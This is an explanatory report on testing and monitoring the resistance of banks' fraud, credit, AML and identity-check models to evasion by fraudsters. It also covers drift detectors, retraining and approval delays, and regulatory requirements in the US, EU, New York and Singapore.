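The percentages from malware are not reliable estimates for banks. An attacker usually loses little by testing a disguised app, while a card thief risks losing a card with each attempt, so resistance may fade more slowly in payments. The finding that ordinary retraining doesn't preserve or restore resistance is more likely to apply to banks, because nothing about it is specific to malware.

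### Where fraud goes after a new control

Long-running official fraud statistics show attackers moving to where defences are weaker. Europe's requirement for a second proof of identity is the clearest case. The EBA reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule does not apply. Losses on credit transfers rose by 16% in 2024, to €2.2 billion. According to Cyprus Mail, the dominant type of credit-transfer fraud in nearly all reporting countries was manipulation of the payer, which a second proof of identity does little to stop.

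Some transfers with the extra check had higher fraud rates than those without it. The official explanation, reported by Payment Expert (2025), is that banks apply the check more consistently to riskier and larger payments. Similarly, a high fraud rate among the payments a fraud model examines may only mean that it examines the riskier ones.

British figures show a similar shift between types of scam. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* says that losses from impersonation, invoice and chief-executive scams fell to record lows in 2025, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. It also says that losses from payments the customer never authorised fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from payments that scammers tricked customers into making rose by 19% to £576.4 million. UK Finance, a trade body, attributes the falls to its members' investment and wants technology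 companies to share the cost of the rises. The figures are consistent with criminals switching from one type of scam to another, but they cannot show that this happened, since online scams might have grown anyway.

Evidence from chip cards in the United States is mixed on whether blocking one kind of fraud shifts it elsewhere. Many countries saw online card fraud jump soon after they introduced chips, which make cards hard to counterfeit. In the United States, a Federal Reserve survey reported by ABA Banking Journal (2018) found that in-person fraud fell and remote fraud rose between 2015 and 2016. But the Kansas City Fed found no such jump for debit cards. On the networks that carry most online debit payments, fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, just as the switch to chips began. It then rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years and by slightly more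 than 2 cents over the two after that.

The Kansas City Fed suggests that American fraudsters had little reason to move, because cards still had magnetic stripes to copy and many payments needed no PIN. In line with this, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that counterfeiting had not declined on those networks. American firms had also adopted fairly advanced defences against online fraud by then. Displacement therefore depends on how well the control works and how much the alternatives pay, so a tester shouldn't assume that every new control sends fraud elsewhere.

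Falling losses are weak evidence that a model has become more robust, since attackers may have found an easier target. If those attackers return, the model may be less prepared than before, because its recent training data contains few examples of their methods. Counterfeit fraud is an old method that has returned on the smaller US debit networks. The Kansas City Fed reports that its rate there fell between 2015 and 2021, then rose by 0.5 cents per $100 to 2.2 cents by 2023. A bank that adds new attacks to its test suite therefore has good reason to keep the old ones.

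## When to re-test, and what approval delays cost

A thorough attack test can take skilled people weeks, so a bank can't repeat all of it every day. Banks monitor their models continuously, but the usual monitors are poorly suited to showing when a model's resistance to attack has fallen. Monitors that showed this could save banks a lot of testing.

### What the usual monitors miss

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of inputs or scores has moved since the bank built the model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes it as the most common monitoring metric in financial services. An analyst sorts payments or applicants into bins, such as score ranges, and compares each bin's share of the total with its old share:

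PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A bin adds a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen, and nothing if its share is unchanged. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary bands: a total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

Suppose ten bins each hold 10% of payments. Fraudsters then learn to disguise their payments so that they all fall into one low-risk bin, and these frauds make up 0.1% of traffic. That bin grows to 10.1%, and the other nine shrink to about 9.989% each:

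PSI = 0.001 × ln(1.01) + 9 × (−0.000111) × ln(0.99889) ≈ 0.00001

The lowest alarm threshold in common use is roughly 9,000 times higher. About 11% of all traffic would have to move into that bin to reach it.

Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the index also varies by chance. Even if nothing has changed, two random samples of n and m payments, sorted into B bins, have an average PSI of about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and a million payments in each sample, that is 0.00002, more than the disguised fraud adds. With 200 loan applicants in each sample, it is 0.09, almost enough to raise an alarm. The review discusses earlier criticism that the fixed bands don't account for sample size or the number of bins. Readings near a band's edge are also unreliable. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022),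 a shift designed to score about 0.25 scored below that cut-off in 27.5% of simulated samples.

A monitor that counts only payments scoring just below the alert threshold can do much better. Suppose 0.2% of payments normally fall in that band, and all the disguised frauds do too. In a million payments, the frauds raise the count in the band from 2,000 to 3,000, while chance would normally move it by about 45. This works against attackers who change a payment only as much as they need to avoid an alert. A thief who composes payments freely may create ones that score far below the threshold, where the extra payments are hard to detect among the honest ones.

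All of these monitors use only inputs or scores. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a monitor without outcomes can detect changes in the inputs but not a change in the right answer for the same inputs. Resistance to attack can also fall without either kind of change. For example, a bank can reduce it by raising the alert threshold, which leaves every payment and score the same. A weakness that nobody has exploited yet also leaves no trace in the data.

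Other detectors watch the model's errors. The Page–Hinkley test, for example, keeps a running total

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (eₜ − ēₜ − δ)

where eₜ is 1 if the model got case t wrong and 0 otherwise, ēₜ is the average error so far, and δ is a small tolerance. It raises an alarm when the total climbs far enough above its lowest point. ADWIN, another common detector, splits recent results into an older and a newer part and raises an alarm if their average errors differ by more than chance would explain.

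Error-based detectors need labels, which arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrates this problem in a simulation using mental-health data. A model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors on its 22 inputs raised only sporadic alarms, unrelated to the size of the change. An error-based detector raised an alarm several steps late when labels were delayed by a week, and raised none when they were delayed by a month. However, the simulation covered only about 33 days, so almost none of the labels delayed by a month arrived before it ended. A longer run might have triggered the alarm, but only after a month of worse decisions.

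Acting on late labels can make a model worse. In a malware experiment in *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020), a drift detector greatly improved results when labels arrived immediately, but with a delay of one day, the model without a detector did better. By the time the detector raised an alarm, the model was learning patterns that were already out of date. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures this risk by dividing the label delay by the time a pattern takes to change. At a ratio of 0.25, the label arrives before the new pattern has replaced the one it describes. If fraudsters switch methods over five days and labels take ten, the ratio is 2, and the old pattern has gone by the time the bank gets the labels.

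Choosing which periods to compare is also difficult. Most detectors compare two windows of data, and Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that drift detection is an ill-posed problem. A card issuer that compared December with November would flag Christmas shopping, while comparing it with the previous December could flag a change that ended months ago.

Monitoring can replace some scheduled checks of ordinary accuracy and is usually the fastest way to find a broken data feed. An alarm is also a good reason to re-test. But monitoring can't replace an attack test, because even perfectly labeled data covers only the attacks people have tried. So a quarter without alarms is weak evidence that a model still resists attack.

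### Four ways to schedule re-tests

| When the bank re-tests | What this catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | Gradual decline that nobody noticed | Anything that happens between tests |
| After a change to the model, threshold or data sources | Damage from the bank's own changes | New attack methods, and vendor changes that nobody announced |
| After an alarm or news of an attack | Threats that someone has already seen | Weaknesses that have not yet caused visible losses |
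| Continuously, on a shadow copy | Most changes, within days | Attacks missing from the automated tests, and failures outside the copy |

Re-testing after a change is the easiest of these to justify, because the bank knows when the change will happen and can test before it takes effect. Ordinary retraining can also undo earlier hardening, as it did in the malware experiments. Changes to thresholds and outside data services should also prompt a re-test, although a bank may be tempted to treat them as minor.

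Testing on fixed dates provides a backstop. If tests are T days apart and a weakness appears at a random time between them, it goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average, which is about 45 days with quarterly tests and six months with annual ones. Shorter intervals make the most sense for payment fraud, where attackers can repeat a successful method many times in a week. A small lender with a few hundred applications a month could reasonably test once a year and after every change.

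A shadow copy is a second copy of a model that receives the same cases as the live one but has no effect on customers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes this as standard practice at large payment processors, which use it to try out new models before release. Testers could also send disguised frauds to the copy every day and measure how many it misses given customers' current spending. They would need to keep the simulated payments out of customers' real histories and the training data. The copy would also need to use the live model's thresholds and data sources, or the tests won't reflect changes to them.

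Alarms and news of attacks are the least reliable basis for a schedule, because a bank that relies on them re-tests only after someone has noticed a problem. But they can reveal attack methods that no tester had thought of. A sensible combination is to re-test after every change, run the automated attacks continuously or at least monthly, and have people search for new attacks on fixed dates and whenever a new method appears.

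### A fixed suite and a refreshed suite

A re-test has to check whether the model has become weaker and whether it resists attacks that have appeared since the last test. Each check needs its own set of attacks.

The fixed suite uses the same starting cases, attack methods and budgets in every test. Suppose it has 400 disguised frauds, of which the model caught 320 at release and catches 300 now. If the tester had drawn a new set of 400 for the second test, the fall from 80% to 75% would be only 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With the same cases, the tester can count how many outcomes changed. If the model now misses 30 frauds it used to catch and catches 10 it used to miss, the difference is 20/√40, or 3.2 standard errors, which is much stronger evidence of a real decline.

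The tester should run the fixed suite on both the original records and recent ones. On the original records, an unchanged model should reproduce its old result, apart from any randomness in the attack. If it doesn't, someone has probably changed a threshold, an input or a vendor's service. Running the suite on recent records also detects changes in how customers behave.

The refreshed suite contains new methods from the bank's own fraud cases, vendors' warnings and published research. It should also include time for testers to try whatever they like, since a list of known attacks can't cover new ones. After using a new method once, testers can add it to the fixed suite with a date attached.

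The bank should report results for old and new attacks separately. Suppose the model catches 80% of 300 old attacks and 40% of 100 new ones. The combined figure is 70%, which looks like a decline from 80% even if the model's performance on the old attacks hasn't changed. A manager could also hide a real decline by adding easy attacks to the suite.

As with a release test, both results need a false-alarm rate and a response agreed in advance. For example, a firm might lower payment limits within a day if robust recall falls more than five points below its level at release, and start work on a new model if the refreshed suite finds a serious weakness. Without an agreed response, the firm could add a bad result to its list of known problems and not act on it.

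### What 38 days of delay cost one bank

Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, studied the delay between starting work on a new model and putting it into use at BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. Labels there typically take 10 days to arrive, and quality checks and validation typically take another 28, so the newest transaction in a model's training data is at least 38 days old when the model goes live.

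The researchers used 1,093,587 transactions spanning 5.6 years. They did not have the bank's live model, so they followed the bank's instructions to build a similar random forest that accepts or refuses transactions. They trained it on the first 400,000 transactions and used the rest to compare ways of deciding when to retrain it, including fixed schedules and detectors that monitor inputs, errors or the model's uncertainty. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions no better than chance.

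The Page–Hinkley test ranked first without delays, scoring 0.5909, but with delays the top method was HDDM-W, a detector that gives recent errors more weight, at 0.5871. A bank that chose its detector from a study without delays could therefore pick the wrong one.

According to the abstract, ignoring delays overestimates detectors' ability to limit the decline by up to 39.86%, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. The scores with and without delays differ by only 0.6%, so the percentage probably describes the gain over never retraining. If a model that was never retrained scored about 0.5776, the best method gained 0.0133 without delays and 0.0095 with them, which makes the gain without delays 40% larger.

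The absolute difference is 0.0038. The researchers estimate that 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the delays affected roughly 1,100 of the nearly 694,000 transactions in the evaluation. Carefully tuning the model's settings before the first release mattered much more. It raised the score from 0.5678 to 0.5887 in a comparison without delays, when the model was retrained every 20,000 transactions.

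HDDM-W needed only 32 retrainings to outperform the best fixed schedule, which used 136. Part of this advantage could be luck, because the study compared seven schedules with at least 17 settings of HDDM-W and picked the winners on the same data it used to score them. The lighter validation workload is a more convincing advantage. The fixed schedule starts a new model about every ten days, so if each one spends 28 days in validation, the bank would always have about three models under review. HDDM-W averaged one retraining every 40 days, which a single validation team could plausibly manage.

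Simonetto and colleagues also halved and doubled the deployment delay without adjusting the detectors. A shorter delay improved results and a longer one made them worse. Most of the best HDDM-W settings remained among the best when the delay doubled, but only one of 17 did when it halved. A bank that speeds up its approvals should therefore retune its detectors.

Delay can also cancel the benefit of retraining. On a separate set of electricity prices, with the same delays of 10 and 28 days, no retraining method did better than leaving the original model unchanged. Retraining helped once the total delay fell to 10 days.

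All of these results concern ordinary drift. Nobody attacked the model, so the small loss at BGL BNP Paribas doesn't show how large the loss would be over 38 days if fraudsters were exploiting a weakness.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

A larger set of experiments seems to contradict HDDM-W's success. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a fixed retraining schedule with two kinds of alarm over 3,933 runs. One alarm went off when recent errors passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN. Each policy allowed at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows accuracy on simulated data after the change, for models that stay frozen between retrainings, as most banks' models do.

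| Type of change | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often used up its allowance on random noise before the real change arrived. Gradual change rarely produced a sharp enough contrast to trigger ADWIN. The alarms did better when old patterns kept returning, but that difference could be due to chance.

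The two studies conflict less than they appear to. At BGL BNP Paribas, fixed schedules were also best for up to seven retrainings, and neither approach had a clear advantage between seven and 22. ADWIN did much worse there than HDDM-W. A bank that can retrain only a few times a year has good reason to use a schedule, while one that retrains often could benefit from a well-tuned detector. Dasari also assumed that labels arrive immediately, so the alarms would probably do worse in a real bank.

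Fraud data is particularly difficult for drift detectors. When Dasari checked a set of 590,000 online payments, 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted significantly, but the model's performance had not consistently fallen. ADWIN, one such detector, used up its allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations. A bank that retrained after every false alarm would create a lot of unnecessary work for its validators, and each new model would need another attack test.

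Slow approval can also unintentionally reduce the number of retrainings. In Dasari's simulation, a new retraining couldn't start while another was in progress. When each retraining took 520 steps and one was scheduled every 500, every second one was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 allowed retrainings took place. Similarly, a bank with one validation team and a 28-day approval process would retrain only every six weeks if it scheduled retraining every three.

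Retraining can be worse than not retraining if the new data contains too few frauds. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024) used about 6.5 million records from the French banking group BPCE to predict whether a newly added payee account would receive fraudulent transfers within 30 days. Most frauds were discovered within days, but the bank labelled an account genuine only after the full 30 days. Fewer than one record in a thousand was fraudulent, so a month of about 540,000 records contained at most a few hundred frauds.

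Amekoe and colleagues found that an XGBoost model trained once on three months of data outperformed, on average, one retrained every month on only the latest month. Retraining every month on the latest three months worked best, with a PR-AUC up to 22% higher than retraining on one month. In March, however, the model that was never retrained beat even the one retrained on three months, perhaps because an old fraud pattern had returned. Models that updated after every new label did worse than XGBoost, and BGL BNP Paribas forbids such updates because nobody could check the data first.

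Rahman and Tabassum followed 1.35 million loans and found that one retraining and two recalibrations over nine years gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.641. Retraining every year gave 0.661, and never retraining gave 0.608. They present the first policy as cheaper and more stable, but the uncertainty ranges for stability overlap heavily. They also trained their 2015 model on loans issued up to the end of 2014. A real lender wouldn't yet know whether many of those borrowers would repay, so the benefit of annual retraining is probably overstated.

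### The approval check as a source of risk

Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built a system that can respond to a fall in a model's performance by retraining it, alerting staff and keeping the current model, or rolling back to the previous version if a new one does badly. It retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough labels have arrived and accuracy has clearly fallen. The new model first handles a fifth of cases. If it does well enough, it handles all of them for a trial period before permanently replacing the old one.

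In the main experiments, labels arrived 800 cases late, and the system had to wait for them once before retraining and once in each of the two trial stages. These waits took up 2,400 of the roughly 6,400 cases in a full cycle. With BGL BNP Paribas's ten-day label delay, the same design would spend 30 days of each cycle waiting for labels.

Removing the staged check, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the system's results on 11 of 13 data streams. The check had rejected many new models that would have been improvements. This suggests that approval can be too cautious, but it is weak evidence against checks at a bank, because the result counts a retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction and none of the streams came from finance. When a retraining counted as much as 100 wrong predictions, the full system did better on five streams than retraining at every alarm. The experiments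 also weighted all errors equally, whereas a bank could lose far more from one badly flawed fraud model than from several missed improvements.

Sadeghian and colleagues warn that rollback can silently restore a model whose known faults prompted the retraining. In a fraud model, those faults may include some that criminals already exploit. The bank should therefore run the refreshed test suite on its fallback version in advance, so that it knows which attacks would work again after a rollback.

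Slow labels also delay recovery, even when the system detects a problem promptly. In an experiment with medical images, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) increased the label delay from 0 to 100 steps. Detection time rose only from 20 steps to 21, but recovery time rose from 54 to 78 because the system had to wait for proof that it was safe to resume normal operation.

A bank's approval process creates the same conflict. A longer check is more likely to find a weakness in the new model, but it keeps the old model's weaknesses in use. With a retraining every T days, the newest training data behind the live model has an average age of

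label delay + deployment delay + T/2

With a 28-day deployment delay, an earlier 10-day delay and monthly retraining, the average lag is 53 days. Retraining twice as often lowers it to about 45 days, and halving the deployment delay instead lowers it to 39. Adding a week of attack testing at the end of the original process raises it from 53 to 60 days.

For a routine update, the extra week probably does little harm. The entire 38-day delay at BGL BNP Paribas worsened results by only 0.0038 on the study's measure, and the old model keeps working reasonably well in the meantime. Delay matters more if the bank is retraining because of an attack. If fraudsters are taking €5,000 a day and the new model would stop 60% of that, each extra week costs €21,000, and more if the method spreads.

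Banks can reduce this conflict by running attack testing alongside the other validation checks and automating the fixed suite so that it runs in hours. They can also build the refreshed suite while waiting for labels, because finding attacks on the old model doesn't require the new one.

During an attack, investigators can write a rule to block the new fraud method, or lower payment limits, while the retrained model is tested. This way, the bank doesn't have to release an untested model or rely only on the failing one. Such a rule will stop some legitimate payments, and fraudsters may learn to avoid it within days, so the bank needs to give it an expiry date and include it in the next re-test.

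## What regulators require today

A bank can abandon its own schedule for attack tests unless a regulator requires them. In the United States, the European Union, Singapore and the United Kingdom, most rules cover broader subjects such as model validation, monitoring and IT security. Among binding laws, the EU's AI Act is the most explicit about attacks on models. But of the four types of model, it classifies only credit scoring as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027.

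The texts also differ in legal force. A regulator can fine a bank for breaking a regulation, but guidance describes what supervisors consider good practice, so its effect depends on how they treat banks that ignore it.

### American guidance on model risk

The main American text is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. One general document has therefore replaced separate texts on two of the four types of model.

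SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition covers credit scores, fraud scores, statistical AML monitoring and face matching. It excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a rule that raises an alert for every cash deposit above a set amount, even though a launderer who learns the amount can stay below it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

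SR 26-2 does not mention adversarial testing. Its examples of testing are out-of-sample and out-of-time tests, comparisons of assumptions and methods, and checks on data. A validator could reasonably attack a model as part of "effective challenge", the guidance's term for critical review by independent experts, but the guidance does not suggest doing so. For monitoring, it lists changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance and market conditions, but not new methods of attack.

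Validation normally comes before first use, except in urgent cases, but a bank can complete it without testing the model against attacks. SR 26-2 sets no interval for repeating validation after the model's release. The earlier guidance, SR 11-7, called for a review of each model at least once a year and for validation of material changes. Under the new guidance, the frequency depends on the model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and practical constraints. A bank that retrains its fraud model every month could take this as a reason to validate often, or as permission to treat each retraining as routine.

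The agencies also promise not to criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2, but a footnote allows them to act against violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that never tested for a particular attack could face such action, most likely after the attack had caused heavy losses.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* doubts that calling the text guidance settles the matter. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act despite its label, and it predicts that examiners will keep asking questions. They probably will, but that Act concerns which rules agencies must submit to Congress, and a bank can now point examiners to a written promise that it won't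 be criticised for non-compliance.

### More questions from examiners, few new duties

In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", particularly on banks' use of AI. The request would invite comments but would not impose new requirements.

Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of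 American banks, most of them far smaller than $30 billion, so state examiners could put these questions to many banks for which SR 26-2 has little relevance.

Another change makes it harder for examiners to act on the answers. In August, the OCC and the FDIC directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes this as a move away from concerns about process and documentation. Until a bank loses money, a missing attack test can easily look like a gap in process. To object, an examiner would need evidence that the weakness is financially material, such as an estimate of expected loss under attack, which a bank that hasn't run the test won't have.

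On 4 November 2026, the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of "super intelligence". The OCC adopted this term after an executive order, and it covers ordinary AI. Examples of use are credit decisions, payments and fraud detection (OCC, 2026). According to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the principles in the April guidance apply to other models.

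The framework has sixteen components, including testing and cybersecurity. Its main principle is that a bank could intensify its controls as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. This is a sensible way to prioritize attack testing, since an agent's tools determine how much damage a fraudster can do by persuading it to misuse them.

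According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and may treat an agent's tools and permissions as part of its attack surface (the points at which someone could attack it). These steps are optional, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. An examiner could use it to ask whether anyone has tested a payment agent by attacking it, but a bank that answers no has not broken a rule.

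### New York's rule on transaction monitoring

New York has a binding rule for AML systems, Part 504, which took effect in 2017. It applies to banks chartered under New York law, New York branches of foreign banks, and money transmitters and cheque cashers licensed by the state. It covers transaction monitoring and the filtering of payments against sanctions lists, whether the system uses statistics or fixed rules. At these institutions, Part 504 therefore covers the cash-deposit rule that SR 26-2 excludes.

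Part 504 requires "end-to-end, pre- and post-implementation testing", which makes it stricter on timing than the federal guidance. For transaction monitoring, this includes, where relevant, reviews of data mapping, detection logic, model validation, and data input and output. For sanctions filtering, the institution must also test how the software matches names.

Part 504 doesn't mention adversarial testing either. A bank could check that every payment reaches the monitoring system, that each rule works as written, and that alerts reach investigators, and still not know whether a launderer could avoid an alert by rearranging payments. But the rule also requires banks to keep analyzing whether their detection scenarios, thresholds and assumptions are still relevant, which would be hard to do well without considering how launderers have adapted. Running disguised laundering schemes through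 the monitoring system is a good way to produce evidence for that analysis.

Part 504 requires the board or a senior officer to certify by 15 April each year that the institution complies. Whoever certifies this has a personal reason to ask for test results, although the rule does not specify how often to run the tests.

Federal AML law separately requires banks to have their AML programmes independently tested. This test covers the whole programme, and examiners don't treat it as a requirement to attack the models. Federal agencies proposed changes to the programme requirements on 7 April 2026, according to the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026).

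### Credit scoring under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest testing duties on high-risk systems, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". This entry does not cover models that score companies. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses little risk and does not profile people, but credit scoring almost always involves profiling.

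The scope of the fraud exception is unclear. For example, a lender might use a model to score how likely a payslip is to be false. If the lender uses that score only to send suspicious applications to investigators, the model is detecting fraud. If the score also feeds into every applicant's credit score, the model is helping to evaluate creditworthiness, and the lender would have a weaker case for the exception.

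Annex III also lists remote biometric identification, but it excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Comparing a selfie with a passport photograph is therefore not high-risk. Searching for the same selfie among all existing customers goes beyond that purpose. It might still not be high-risk, because the Act defines remote identification as happening without the person's active involvement, and an applicant takes the selfie knowingly. Annex III does not list banks' AML monitoring.

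For credit models, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, which includes a bank that builds its own credit model.

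Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resistance to attack but does not prescribe testing by simulated attack. Article 55 mentions "adversarial testing", but it applies to the most powerful general-purpose AI models. A lender could argue that it can show resistance in another way, such as by verifying incomes, but it would have trouble showing that the verification works without trying to get past it.

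It is also uncertain how far Article 15 applies to dishonest applicants. Its general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. This clearly includes a hacker who corrupts training data, but an applicant who overstates income is harder to classify, because applicants are allowed to use the form but not to enter false information. The article also refers to inputs designed to cause a mistake, which suggests that it covers false applications too, and a cautious lender would test for them.

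Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it into service, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. This matches the advice to write a release rule before seeing the results. However, Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those could include the risk that a defence against false payslips wrongly refuses more honest applicants from one group, but they don't include the lender's own losses from false payslips. A lender that follows only Article 9 could therefore concentrate on harm to applicants and pay little attention to those losses, even though Article 15 covers such attacks.

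Under Article 43, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

This definition could let a lender retrain a model without a new assessment. Suppose the first assessment describes monthly retraining on the latest twelve months of loans, and after one of these retrainings the share of disguised defaulters the model catches falls from 70% to 40%. Because the retraining was foreseen, it probably doesn't trigger a new assessment. The lender may well be violating Article 15, which requires resistance to attack throughout the system's life, but no one is obliged to run the test that would reveal the fall. A lender can close this gap by including a minimum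 robust recall in its documented retraining plan, so that a version below the minimum would be outside the plan.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after release, so that they can check whether the system still complies. Financial institutions can build this into their existing monitoring.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date until their design changes significantly, so a credit model that a bank releases in November 2027 could avoid the requirements for years. Once the duties apply, a provider that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

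The EBA compared the Act's requirements for credit scoring with existing banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions, though it expected that banks might need some effort to combine the two. For Article 15, the most relevant existing law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Banks can reuse much of their DORA work on cybersecurity. The gap in that work is most likely to be evasion through the application form, because an applicant can lie about income without breaching any system.

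### European rules for the other three models

DORA requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the IT systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Its detailed rules also require testing before a system goes into use and after maintenance. Any of the four models could be part of such a system, but the required tests mainly cover software and security, such as vulnerability scans and code reviews.

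Authorities select certain larger or riskier firms for threat-led penetration testing, in which hired attackers imitate real criminals. A test has four stages:

1. The firm proposes which critical functions to include, and the authority approves the scope. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test.
2. An outside threat-intelligence provider studies who might attack the firm and how, and develops realistic scenarios.
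3. The testers attack live systems for at least twelve weeks without warning the firm's defenders.
4. Testers and defenders replay the attack together, and the firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses.

This is adversarial testing in the full sense, but it usually targets the bank's IT systems rather than its models. Testers succeed if they steal an employee's password and reach the payment system, even if the fraud model would have flagged any payments they then made. A bank could choose a scenario in which the testers must also get disguised payments past the model, which would be a good use of a test it has to pay for anyway.

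Threat-led tests normally take place every three years, though the authority can change the interval. A fraud model that a bank retrains monthly would go through 36 versions in three years. The tests are run on live systems, so they can't screen a model before its first use.

European payment rules affect fraud models more directly, through an exemption from strong customer authentication. A payment firm can skip the second proof of identity for a remote payment if it rates the payment as low-risk in a real-time risk analysis. To use the exemption for card payments of up to €250, the firm must keep fraud at or below 0.06% of the value of its remote card payments. If those payments total €200 million in a quarter, fraud can be at most €120,000.

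A firm that exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption at that level. It also needs a yearly audit of its methodology, model and fraud rates. This rule ties a fraud model's use to actual losses more closely than any other described here. The limit applies whichever method the fraudsters used, but the restriction comes only after months of fraud.

Regulators are most specific about identity checks. Under the EBA's guidelines on remote customer onboarding, which have applied since October 2023, a bank should assess a system before using it, including with tests for impersonation fraud and an end-to-end test of the process. The bank should review the system again if it finds faults, if its exposure to money laundering changes, or if it believes fraud attempts have increased. This process closely resembles a deployment gate with triggers for re-testing. The guidelines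 set no pass mark, so a bank would have to take one from the laboratory standards for liveness checks or set its own.

There is no equivalent requirement for AML monitoring. Banks must have their AML controls independently audited where their size and business justify it, and DORA covers the underlying IT, but neither the audit requirement nor DORA requires anyone to test the monitoring by inserting disguised laundering schemes.

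### Singapore's guidelines for every kind of AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They therefore cover any of the four types of model that uses AI, as well as agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Institutions can adapt their approach to their level of risk.

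According to Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the MAS requirements on oversight and risk-management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Requirements on AI life-cycle controls, which would normally include a test before release, follow on 7 October 2028, along with those on staff and technical capability. A bank in Singapore therefore has two years before MAS expects it to have the life-cycle controls in place.

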